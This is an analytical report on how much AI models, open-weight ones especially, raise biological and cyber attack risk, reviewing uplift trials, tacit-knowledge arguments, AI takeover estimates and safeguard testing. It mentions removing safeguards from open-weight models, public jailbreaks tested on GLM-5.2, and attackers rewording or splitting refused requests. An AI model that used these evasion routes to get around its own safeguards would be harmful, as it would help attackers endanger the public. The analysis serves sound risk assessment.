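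At $1 million to $10 million a life, the cost is between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of publishing the weights are that large. He still favours publishing them because this might reduce the later danger of AI takeover, in which systems able to do all human intellectual work escape human control. He puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30%, and expects perhaps 20% of people to die from takeover and other causes. Open weights could help by letting researchers outside the AI companies retrain models freely and study their inner workings, and by making the public more aware of what AI can do.

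He doesn't work out how large the reduction would have to be, but his figures imply it. Twenty percent of 8.2 billion people is about 1.6 billion deaths, so a year of open release would make up for 100,000 deaths if it reduced that number by one part in 16,000. For someone who expects 0.1% of people to die, the reduction would have to be about 1.2%, or 200 times as large.

By Greenblatt's figures, almost any improvement in safety would be enough, so the conclusion depends on whether open weights reduce the risk of takeover at all. He admits that they could increase it by helping outsiders build more capable models.

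He therefore won't campaign for releases that impose "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, and he would consider a company that made one to be acting unilaterally and aggressively. But he thinks people who worry most about AI takeover shouldn't campaign against such releases either. He would probably oppose open weights once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 1.5 times or survive and copy themselves without human help. Giving outside safety researchers better access to closed models would remove much of the benefit he sees in open weights.

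In the meantime, he wants developers to filter virology out of the training data, which he guesses might cut the risk to a half or a third. He also wants much stricter screening of DNA orders, which he thinks could remove most of the risk from amateurs.

Readers challenged both sides of his calculation. One thought an increase of 0.1 points was too low. Another doubted that many terrorists try to cause as much damage as they can, since cheap, destructive attacks are already possible but rarely happen. A third objected that safety researchers had barely used the weights of the largest DeepSeek models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If that's right, developers could publish small models and keep the most capable ones closed without hindering research much. Someone replied that researchers did use models with 70 billion parameters and would probably move to larger ones.

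Another reader compared the estimate with ordinary pandemics. On that reader's figures, epidemics and pandemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population a year between 1900 and 2023, which would be 2.36 million people in 2025. An extra 100,000 deaths would raise that toll by about 4%. Greenblatt replied that more formal estimates based on expert surveys existed, but he thought they weren't yet public.

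*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, is neutral for a different reason. It also focuses on takeover, and suggests that safe closed models could use the lag of about six months to warn people about dangerous open ones and help them prepare. Its writer doubts that open weights are sustainable in the long term, but would rather wait for this to become clear than spend political effort on a ban now.

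### From past models to the next one

The case for open release is weakest where it extends findings about past models to future ones. When Kapoor and colleagues made their low estimate in February 2024, they assumed that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The large jump in cyber ability that AISI saw in April 2026 puts that assumption in doubt. NTIA acknowledged the same limitation, writing that its report gave "relatively little insight" into future releases.

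A steady improvement in models can produce a sudden increase in risk. Suppose that an attack has five steps, that a person must complete all of them, and that each new model raises the chance of success at every step by 20 percentage points. With invented figures:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all five | Added by the latest model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | – |
| 40% | 1% | 1 point |
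| 60% | 8% | 7 points |
| 80% | 33% | 25 points |

Someone who measured the first improvement would correctly report a marginal risk of about one point, but would badly underestimate the risk from the third if they expected later improvements to add the same amount. A rule that allowed releases because earlier ones had done little harm would have the same flaw.

Years without a catastrophe count against predictions that the models of those years would lead to one, but they are much weaker evidence about a model that can do things its predecessors couldn't. Özcan and colleagues therefore go slightly too far in warning that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety".

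Supporters of open release make a good point that closed models usually reach new capabilities before open-weight ones do. Testers can measure what a closed model does without its safeguards and learn months in advance what an open-weight model may soon be able to do. This is why NTIA wanted the government to track the lag between the two. But the warning helps only if someone tests for the danger and can act on the result. An American restriction on open release might not achieve much either, since Chinese companies lead in open-weight models and could publish something similar.

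The invented figures also suggest that marginal risk would stay low if one of the five steps depended on something no model can supply. If the chance of completing that step stayed at 10%, raising the chance for each of the other four to 80% would give a person only a 4% chance of success.

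## The view that advice from a model is not what stops an attacker

Some biosecurity researchers think a biological attack requires at least one thing no model can supply. An attacker needs materials, equipment, practical skill and the will to kill many people, and advice alone provides none of these. If that's right, both the safeguards on closed models and the release of open weights matter less than the people debating them assume.

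Steph Guerra leads research on AI and biology at RAND, an American nonprofit research institute. In an interview with RAND, she called getting information out of a model "one small step on what would be a long pathway". An attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test the biological agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. She said this even though her team had found it cheap to remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

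Guerra also said that safeguards might stop a lone actor but wouldn't, by themselves, slow down a sophisticated state with a bioweapons programme. This fits the definition of uplift, because a state has its own scientists and laboratories and can adapt its own models, so it loses little when a company's chatbot refuses to help. Lone attackers and terrorist groups are much further from being able to build such weapons. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) noted that they had often attempted biological attacks, but with limited success because the work is so complex.

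Guerra says in RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) that models could lower technical, operational and motivational barriers. But she told Axios, in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

### Multiplying the stages

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attack has five necessary stages and that a person has a 50% chance of succeeding at each, regardless of how the others went.

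| Help from the model (invented figures) | Calculation | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5⁵ | 3.1% |
| One stage rises to 90% | 0.9 × 0.5⁴ | 5.6% |
| All five stages rise to 60% | 0.6⁵ | 7.8% |

Raising the chance of success at one stage from 50% to 90% adds only 2.5 percentage points to the overall chance. Even making that stage certain to succeed would only double the original overall chance. Raising every stage by ten points, to 60%, adds 4.7 points. Guerra's "one small step" is therefore reassuring if models help at one stage, but much less so if they help a little at all of them.

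Researchers disagree about how much of a biological attack models can help with. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) claims they can now give meaningful guidance "across the pathogen engineering process". That would cover several stages, but not turning the pathogen into a weapon or releasing it. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* suggests AI may lower the barriers at some stages more than at others. Most tests cover designing and producing a pathogen. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that researchers understand the operational side less well.

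Help at a single stage can still matter a lot to someone who is good at the others. A person with a 90% chance of succeeding at each of four stages and a 20% chance at the fifth has a 13% chance of completing all five. If a model raises the chance at the weak stage to 90%, the overall chance rises to 59%. This may be part of the reason most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices.

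The stages of a real attack aren't independent, because the same skills and resources help at several of them. Suppose an attack has five stages. Half of the people who attempt it are skilled and have a 90% chance of passing each stage, while the other half have a 10% chance. The average chance at each stage is 50%. But anyone who passes the first stage is probably skilled, so their chance of passing the second is 82%. About 30% of attempts succeed overall, almost ten times the 3.1% that comes from multiplying the averages.

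In this example, the total risk is higher, but help at one stage barely changes it. If a model raised the unskilled half's chance of success to 90% at a single stage, they would still fail at the others, and the overall chance would stay at about 30%. If it raised their chance to 90% at every stage, the overall chance would double to 59%. So whether a model helps at every stage matters even more when the stages depend on each other.

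Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes the mistake of listing many stages, giving each a probability and multiplying them to get a small answer. Multiplying is correct if each probability assumes the earlier stages succeeded, but people often forget this. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose argument also appears in the Alignment Forum's *Multiple stage fallacy*, adds that someone who avoids assigning high probabilities can make anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. Dividing the same attack into ten stages instead of five, at 50% each, lowers the estimate from about 3% to 0.1%.

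The calculation also assumes that the attacker gets only one try at each stage. Two independent tries per stage would raise the chance of passing each one from 50% to 75%, and the overall chance of success from 3.1% to 24%. A model that helps someone work out why an attempt failed could therefore be more useful than one that only supplies the original instructions.

### Motive and materials

People who agree that information isn't the main obstacle disagree about what is. Some say it is a lack of motive. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, according to Transformer, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. The deadliest in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people.

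This is good evidence that very few trained biologists want to carry out an attack, but it is little evidence about people who want to and can't. In a country of 300 million people where one in a million has the motive and, independently, one in a thousand has the skill, 300 people would have the motive, but on average only 0.3 would have both. If models raised the share with the skill to one in a hundred, the average would rise to 3 without any change in motives. Amodei is worried about this group of malicious people of ordinary ability, who could get the expertise they lack from a model.

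A lack of materials might also be what stops an attacker. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* argues that AI tools already help moderately skilled people but can't replace access to vital parts of the biology supply chain. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar, thinks the emphasis on materials comes from nuclear weapons, where the main difficulty is getting scarce materials. According to George Mason University (2024), she considers knowledge the more significant barrier for biological weapons.

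Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that there had been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to say whether a lack of knowledge is what prevents them.

### Tacit knowledge

Ouagrham-Gormley is referring largely to tacit knowledge, which is skill that people have but find hard to put into words. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) traces the idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek and to Michael Polanyi, who argued that scientists rely on know-how they absorb through tradition and practice.

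In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley cites the Soviet anthrax programme as evidence. The designers sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan, but the staff there took five years to produce the weapon. They couldn't fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the original institute came to work beside them. Even then, they needed three more years of experiments to adapt the process to the site.

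She argues that some of this knowledge belongs to individuals, some exists only within a team, and some lies in how an organisation runs its work. No single person has all of it, and secrecy makes it harder for a covert group to build. In her view, a model's instructions are just another protocol. A novice can't tell when they're wrong, and even correct instructions don't give someone laboratory skills.

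In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by working alongside someone experienced. She points to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had an estimated $1 billion and a team of specialists but harmed nobody when it sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop. One reader who had worked with DNA found her account slightly exaggerated and thought the cult had been unusually incompetent. Olvera accepts that automated laboratories may eventually replace much of this hands-on skill, but says today's are built for particular projects and wouldn't suit a novice.

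In the main reply, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey warn that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. They break technical success down into parts, such as choosing between alternatives and dealing with unexpected problems, and argue that a model can explain these in words, after which the knowledge is no longer tacit.

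Their main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb without any scientific training. He learned from the internet and solved problems as they came up. His case weakens the claim that tacit knowledge is always a barrier, because it shows that a determined amateur can sometimes manage without an apprenticeship. But he was doing chemistry, so he had no living organism to keep alive. He also did not use a language model, so his case provides no evidence of how much one adds.

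The Soviet case has limits too. The factory had to produce a weapon for a state, but a lone attacker might settle for something much cruder. Its staff also worked from written protocols, whereas someone using a model can describe what went wrong and get a response. This works only if the person notices the problem and describes it accurately, which takes some skill.

Brent and McKelvey also questioned three models from 2024 and judged their guidance accurate, but only laboratory trials with people can show whether novices can follow it. The Belfer Center agrees that models can help substitute for knowledge that once took decades to acquire. To explain this, Götting suggests that people may call some knowledge tacit only because they need years of experience to connect its many scattered details, while a model can connect them without that experience.

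Practical skill matters at every stage of an attack, so if Brent and McKelvey are right, a model could raise all five probabilities. On Ouagrham-Gormley's view, it may improve planning but leave most of the other probabilities roughly unchanged. Her case seems stronger for a complete weapons programme than for any single laboratory task, because she also stresses how hard it is to make the stages work together.

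### Cyber attacks have no laboratory stage

The argument is weaker for cyber attacks because an attacker doesn't need to grow anything or handle fragile materials. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) use a standard model of an attack with seven stages, from researching the target to achieving the attacker's goal, such as stealing data. All seven can take place on computers. The researchers analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyber attacks and found examples throughout the seven stages.

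They worry mainly that AI will sharply reduce the time and expertise that some stages of an attack require. In early 2025 they concluded that models mostly made attackers faster and let them work on a larger scale, without enabling breakthroughs, but that finding is now old. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws. A model like that does some of the work itself, so "advice" no longer adequately describes its contribution.

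Attackers can also repeat their attempts with little effort. If an attack has seven independent stages, each with a 50% chance of success, it has a 0.8% chance of succeeding against one target, but 1,000 such attacks would succeed about eight times on average. If a model raised the chance at every stage to 60%, the average would rise to about 28. Software often shows at once whether something worked, while a failed biological experiment can take weeks and leave a novice with no idea why it failed.

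Skill, motive and a vulnerable target still matter, and defenders can stop an attack by blocking any necessary stage. Rodriguez and colleagues look for bottlenecks, the stages that attackers find hardest, so that defenders know where to concentrate. But a better model might remove a bottleneck in software.

### RAND's four lines of defence

If no single barrier is reliable, it makes sense to put obstacles at every stage of an attack. RAND (2026) proposes nine measures, which Guerra groups into four lines of defence. The measures are meant for attacks at least ten times the scale of Covid-19.

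| Line of defence | Measures | Does it work whatever model the attacker uses? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit access to dangerous information and AI tools | 3 | No. It works only on tools whose safeguards or access rules still hold |
| Limit access to materials, for example by screening DNA orders | 1 | Mostly |
| Detect misuse early | 2 | Partly. Monitoring a model requires a host, but suppliers can still report suspicious orders |
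| Respond quickly and identify the attacker, which may also deter attacks | 3 | Yes |

DNA screening catches a suspicious order whether the buyer used Claude, an altered open-weight model or a textbook. But AI could eventually make screening less effective. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists of dangerous sequences won't be enough once people can easily design new organisms, though it considers this well beyond today's systems. Transformer reported that, in early 2026, American law didn't require anyone to screen DNA orders, so people who count on the difficulty of getting materials to stop an attacker are relying partly on screening that suppliers may not do.

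Detection is most useful when organisations share what they see. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* explains that signs that look ambiguous to one company can form a clear pattern when combined. If someone runs an open-weight model privately, their conversations will be missing from that pattern, but their purchases may still be visible.

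Response and attribution matter most against states, which can get around limits on information and materials but may fear being identified. An attacker who expects to die won't be deterred in the same way. Fast detection of an outbreak and a quick medical response would reduce deaths whoever was responsible.

Ouagrham-Gormley would put more weight on export controls and inspections, whose effects don't depend on which model a covert programme uses. Export controls force the programme to combine equipment from different sources, which exposes gaps in its knowledge. Even the threat of an inspection can make the programme stop work or move its equipment.

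RAND warns that some of its nine measures will take years to build and that several lose their effect if the United States acts alone. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by months, so one with similar capabilities could be released well before the defences that don't depend on the model are ready.

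## How much a model without safeguards helps with dangerous tasks

Researchers can partly test whether a model's advice gets anyone closer to a biological weapon. They give one group a model and the internet, give another only the internet, and compare the results. Since 2024 they have tried this with students, arts graduates and trained biologists, on tasks ranging from written questions to two months of laboratory work.

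An uplift trial measures how much an unprotected model helps with dangerous tasks only if the model's safeguards are off. If they are on, it measures residual uplift, which is the help people can still get despite the safeguards. A trial can also fall between the two, for example if the company switches off its classifiers but leaves the refusal training in place.

### Why a test score is not uplift

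Developers often report how well a model answers difficult biology questions. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialities. Open-weight models now beat experts on such tests too. Reflection AI reports that its Beam model scored 61% on questions about practical work with dangerous pathogens, where 31% is enough to beat the median expert (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

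These scores describe only the model, but uplift also depends on the person using it, who has to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and act on correct ones.

In an invented example, a model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly, and a novice with a search engine answers 50%. With the model, the novice answers only 60%, because they ask vague questions and sometimes reject good answers. The uplift is 10 percentage points, which can't be calculated from the model's own score. If the task also requires laboratory work, even the novice's score with the model is a poor guide to their chance of success.

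### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Earlier hands-on studies had been short or had involved no more than ten people.

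Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no teacher or written protocols, on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether they completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The assessors didn't know which group had made each sample.

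| Outcome | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.79 |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Succeeded at growing cells, regular attenders only | 62.5% (40 of 64) | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 1.28 |

The group with models did slightly worse on the main outcome (5.2% against 6.6%), but only nine people in the trial completed it. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models greatly lowering or greatly raising the success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. They calculate that with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds. The small difference between the groups is therefore not proof that models don't help.

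The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated the uplift on a typical task of this kind at about 1.4 times (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the models help at all. They added this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than one they had committed to in advance. It still suggests that a very large effect on a single task is unlikely for these models and users.

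The clearest sign that the models helped is partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. That group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Some of these participants might have finished the sequence with more time.

The models ran without safety classifiers but presumably still had their refusal training. This training probably made little difference, since a model has no obvious reason to refuse a question about growing harmless cells. The estimate of 1.4 is therefore a fair guide to how much an unprotected model of mid-2025 helped a beginner with ordinary laboratory work.

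### Why good models helped so little

The participants' records suggest some reasons. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices couldn't easily spot these errors. The group with models first requested materials sooner than the other group, but was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

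People also didn't use the models especially well. Forty percent never uploaded a picture, although judging cells by eye is part of the work. Those who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least. People with and without models both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with models lost some confidence in them, while people without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

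More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which suggests that such tacit skills don't always require an apprenticeship. But very few people in either group could do all three central tasks.

A real attempt would be harder than the trial in several ways. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA work, and didn't ask participants to combine the tasks into one project. But the trial probably understates the danger in other ways, because participants had four hours of training with models, couldn't study at home, and used models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

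Forecasters had expected a bigger effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a companion survey, reports that experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) put the success rates at 12% with the internet and 27% with models. They also said they would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future repeat of the trial found that models made novices five times as successful. Presumably they expect the risk to rise less than the success rate because much of it comes from accidents or from people who already have the skills, or because novices would still face obstacles outside the laboratory.

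### Biology on a screen

Novices gained much more when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten participants without a science background answered most of the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and each usually did one long task, either with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

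| Average score | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| One coding task from the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with models got roughly three and a half times as many answers right as novices without them. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the figure in the same words. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the change in accuracy.

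That is still a large effect, and the best models could have helped more. On a test of molecular biology, novices with models scored 25%, while the models on their own scored 49%. Someone who copied a good model's answers would have outscored most of the people who worked with one. These results call for caution because the same ten people produced nearly all the results on written questions, and all participants knew whether they had a model.

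Long-Form Virology was the only set on which models gave no advantage. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the key research paper, and they suspect that this removed most of what the models could add. If so, part of the uplift on the other sets came from finding the right source quickly. Refusals may also explain the result. The tasks concern the construction of a biological agent, and when the researchers tested four models alone on them, two refused most or all of the requests. The instructions for human participants also left out a section by mistake, so this result is only weak evidence about how much models help.

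Safeguards were on throughout, so the trial measured only the uplift that remained with them in place. Zhang and colleagues stress that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. This figure came from an automated analysis of what participants wrote, so anyone who met a refusal and didn't mention it counted as having no difficulty. The same analysis found signs of model refusals in what 25% of participants with models wrote, but also in what 22% of participants without models wrote, so it can't have been very reliable. Many of the questions also contained little for a model to refuse. Reflection AI points out that the Virology Capabilities Test leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

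The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar effect when people without a scientific background wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, their odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with a frontier model as with the internet alone (interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI does not report the state of the model's safeguards or the two success rates, so the increase could be from 10% to 34% or from 50% to 82%. The result also doesn't show whether these people could carry out the protocols they wrote.

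Models helped more with written tasks in Zhang's study than with lab work in Hong's, most likely because a model can answer a written question outright but can't physically do lab work. Better models can't explain the difference, because participants in both studies used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Safeguards can't explain it either, because Zhang's participants faced more of them and still gained more.

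### Planning an attack

In other trials, people write a plan for an attack and experts judge how well it would work. The first of these trials are now mainly of historical interest. In 2024, RAND compared teams that had models from the summer of 2023 with teams that had only the internet, and found no statistically significant difference in how viable their plans were. The teams with models used public versions with safeguards on, and complained of refusals. The same year, OpenAI tested a research version of GPT-4 that was less inclined to refuse. Half of the 100 participants were biologists with PhDs and half were students. The uplift was mild at most and not statistically significant.

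Amazon has since run a much larger trial, in which 527 people planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks in a controlled exercise (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). The participants who planned biological attacks had taken at least one relevant college course but hadn't finished a degree in the subject.

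Gupta and colleagues divided participants into three groups. One planned with only the internet, one used a model from the start, and one planned without a model on the first day and then revised the plan with a model on the second. This allowed them to measure separately how much the model helped people create a plan and how much it helped them improve one. Between four and six experts rated each plan without knowing whether a model had contributed.

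Uplift counted as material only if the improvement was statistically significant after correction for the large number of comparisons, covered at least a tenth of the rating scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Only radiological attacks met this standard. Biology, with 139 participants, showed the least uplift of the four fields. On the lowest of the experts' average ratings, biological plans made with the model had a 7% chance of delivering the weapon and a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties.

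In 19% of the biological cases, experts rated the model's instruction as equal to that of an experienced teacher with a PhD, but good instruction didn't reliably produce better plans. A small but real improvement would not meet the demanding standard for material uplift. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the ratings are only informed guesses about what would have happened.

Amazon tested a pre-release model, before adding the mitigations that the results prompted. The safeguards were therefore at most partly on, so the trial comes closer than Zhang's to measuring an unprotected model. The finding is also self-reported, and Amazon was deciding at the time whether and how to release the model.

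Anthropic tests its own models in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues note that in Anthropic's trials, Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 notably helped novices plan how to acquire biological weapons, and that this contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. For Mythos Preview, the company reported a trial with 33 PhD biologists. Those with model access earned an average of 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, but even the best plans were not fully workable. These figures are also self-reported, and they reflect a model without safeguards only if refusals didn't lower the scores of the biologists who used it.

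Reflection AI ran a small trial before it released Beam in November 2026. Twenty people attempted a planning task with either Beam or Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available, and the median score was zero for both. The trial addresses marginal risk, but it can't measure uplift because it had no internet-only group. The result is weak evidence even about marginal risk, because a task that almost nobody can do won't distinguish a slightly helpful model from a useless one. Any refusals by the models would also have lowered the scores.

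### Nobody has tested experts in the laboratory

No published laboratory trial has measured how much a model helps trained biologists with work of this kind. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. The best evidence is therefore about novices, though most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors.

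A person's starting chance of success matters because the same ratio adds more percentage points when that chance is higher. If a model makes people 1.4 times as likely to succeed, a novice's chance rises from 5% to 7%, a gain of 2 percentage points, while a trained person's rises from 50% to 70%, a gain of 20.

It is unknown whether the ratio would be the same for experts. They can spot a wrong sequence, ask a precise question and do the practical work, which is where novices got stuck. But they also know much of what a model would tell them, so it may help them less. The planning trials are weak evidence that experts do benefit. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, a model raised the accuracy of biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by only 0.25, although neither change was statistically significant. The biologists in Anthropic's trial gained considerably more, with a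 far better model. But novices also gained a lot in planning and much less in the lab, and the same could be true of experts.

A trial with experts would be expensive, because their time costs more than students' time. It would also be awkward to run, because the tasks would have to be hard enough to leave room for improvement, which brings them closer to work that nobody should publish. And it would be slow. Hong's participants finished in August 2025 and the results came out the following February, by which time the companies had released newer models. People with intermediate experience, such as biology students with a year or two of laboratory practice, would be easier to recruit, but nobody seems to have tested them in a laboratory either.

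### In cyber, testers watch the model work alone

Researchers who study cyber attacks rarely compare people with and without a model. They usually give the model a task and a set of tools and see how far it gets by itself. This makes sense because the model can do the work itself, while in biology it could only describe it. These tests are also quick, and testers can repeat them as often as they like. AISI normally runs each task ten times per model.

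A model's success rate when working alone can be close to the uplift it gives a novice, though the two are not the same. Suppose a model breaks into a test system in 30% of attempts, and an untrained person with ordinary tools would succeed 1% of the time. If the person only has to give the model its target, their chance of success rises by about 29 percentage points. A professional who would succeed 80% of the time anyway may gain nothing in success rate, but could save days of work or attack many more targets. Testing the model alone doesn't measure either benefit.

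UK AISI measures tasks partly by how long a human expert would need to do them. In early 2023, the best models could complete cyber tasks that take an expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025 they could complete tasks that take an expert more than an hour, and the length was doubling at least every eight months or so. Over a similar period, the models' success rate on tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience rose from just over 10% to 50%. These figures cover models released up to October 2025, so they don't include the large jump that AISI saw in April 2026.

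Short tasks don't show whether a model can carry an attack through from beginning to end. AISI therefore has longer exercises, including "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a network that takes 32 steps. Long chains are unforgiving. If a model has the same chance of success at every step and gets one try at each, its chance of finishing changes as follows:

| Chance of success at each step (invented) | Chance of completing all 32 |
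|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

If a model's success rate at each step rises from 90% to 98%, its results on short tasks barely change, but it goes from almost never finishing the attack to finishing about half the time. Real models can often try again after a mistake, so their chance of finishing depends less steeply on the success rate at each step.

The number of steps a model completes matters, as well as whether it finishes. A model that gets stuck at step 25 has failed to carry out the attack alone, but it has done most of the work for a person who can manage the remaining steps. The share of attacks that the model finishes by itself therefore understates how much it helps that person.

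As in biology, test results depend on the safeguards in place. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completes most exploit-writing tasks for approved users but almost none for users with ordinary access. A test using only ordinary access would therefore mainly measure OpenAI's safeguards and show almost nothing about what the model could do without them.

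## How much of that help safeguards remove in deployed models

No published trial appears to have directly measured how much help safeguards remove. Such a trial would compare how many people complete a dangerous task in two groups, one using a model with safeguards and the other using the same model without them. Researchers and companies instead have four kinds of indirect evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
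|---|---|---|
| Refusal rates | Which dangerous requests a model declines | Whether other wording would work, and whether the answers would help anyone |
| Detail of the answers | Whether an answer has any relevant content | Whether the content is correct, and whether the person could use it |
| Effort by expert testers | How long the safeguards delay a skilled attacker | How long a novice would need, and how many would give up |
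| Observed misuse | What some real attackers tried and achieved | How much misuse the host missed, and what the attackers would have done without the model |

A model's refusal rate can be very different from the share of uplift its safeguards remove. Suppose a project needs answers to 20 questions and the model refuses 18 of them. If the person could have found those 18 answers in a textbook and needed help only with the other two, the safeguards have removed almost none of the uplift. Refusing only those two questions would have removed nearly all of it.

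### Refusals depend on how a request looks

GLM-5.2, the open-weight model from Z.ai, shows how much refusals can vary with the wording of a request. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, examined it in July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers openly malicious cyber requests, practical exploit-writing tasks and sensitive biology questions.

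The malicious cyber requests were 30 single messages about activities such as planning attacks, sabotage and avoiding common defences. Each one stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly available jailbreaks on each model and kept the one that worked best. Even with that jailbreak, GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests.

CAISI tested exploit writing with ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser, into working exploits. The model works as an agent and can use software tools over as many as 300 turns. GLM-5.2 never refused on the ten tasks CAISI checked for refusals, but it was much less capable at this work than the strongest closed models.

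The difference probably comes from the stated purpose, since exploit writing is dual-use. The refusals stop people who say they intend harm, but an attacker has no reason to reveal a motive, and the refusals do little to stop someone who asks only for the technical work.

Ten tasks is a small sample. A model that refused a quarter of such tasks at random would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none of the ten. But GLM-5.2 could have refused at any of up to 300 turns in each task and never did, so its safeguards probably don't offer much protection against this kind of use.

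GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail. It answered fewer than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested, so its safety training seems to have had some effect.

SaferAI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 found a larger gap. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's cyber or biology tasks, while The Next Web reports that Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. SaferAI's findings on GLM-5.2 agree with CAISI's about practical cyber work, but CAISI found that the model blocked some biology questions. The most likely explanation is that the two assessments used different questions, which is a good reason not to quote a single refusal rate for a model.

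SaferAI's unfinished test is strong evidence that Opus 4.7's safeguards cover this kind of cyber work. It is weaker evidence that they would stop a determined attacker, who would reword a refused request or split it into smaller ones. The test also produced no score for the protected model, so it can't show how much help remained.

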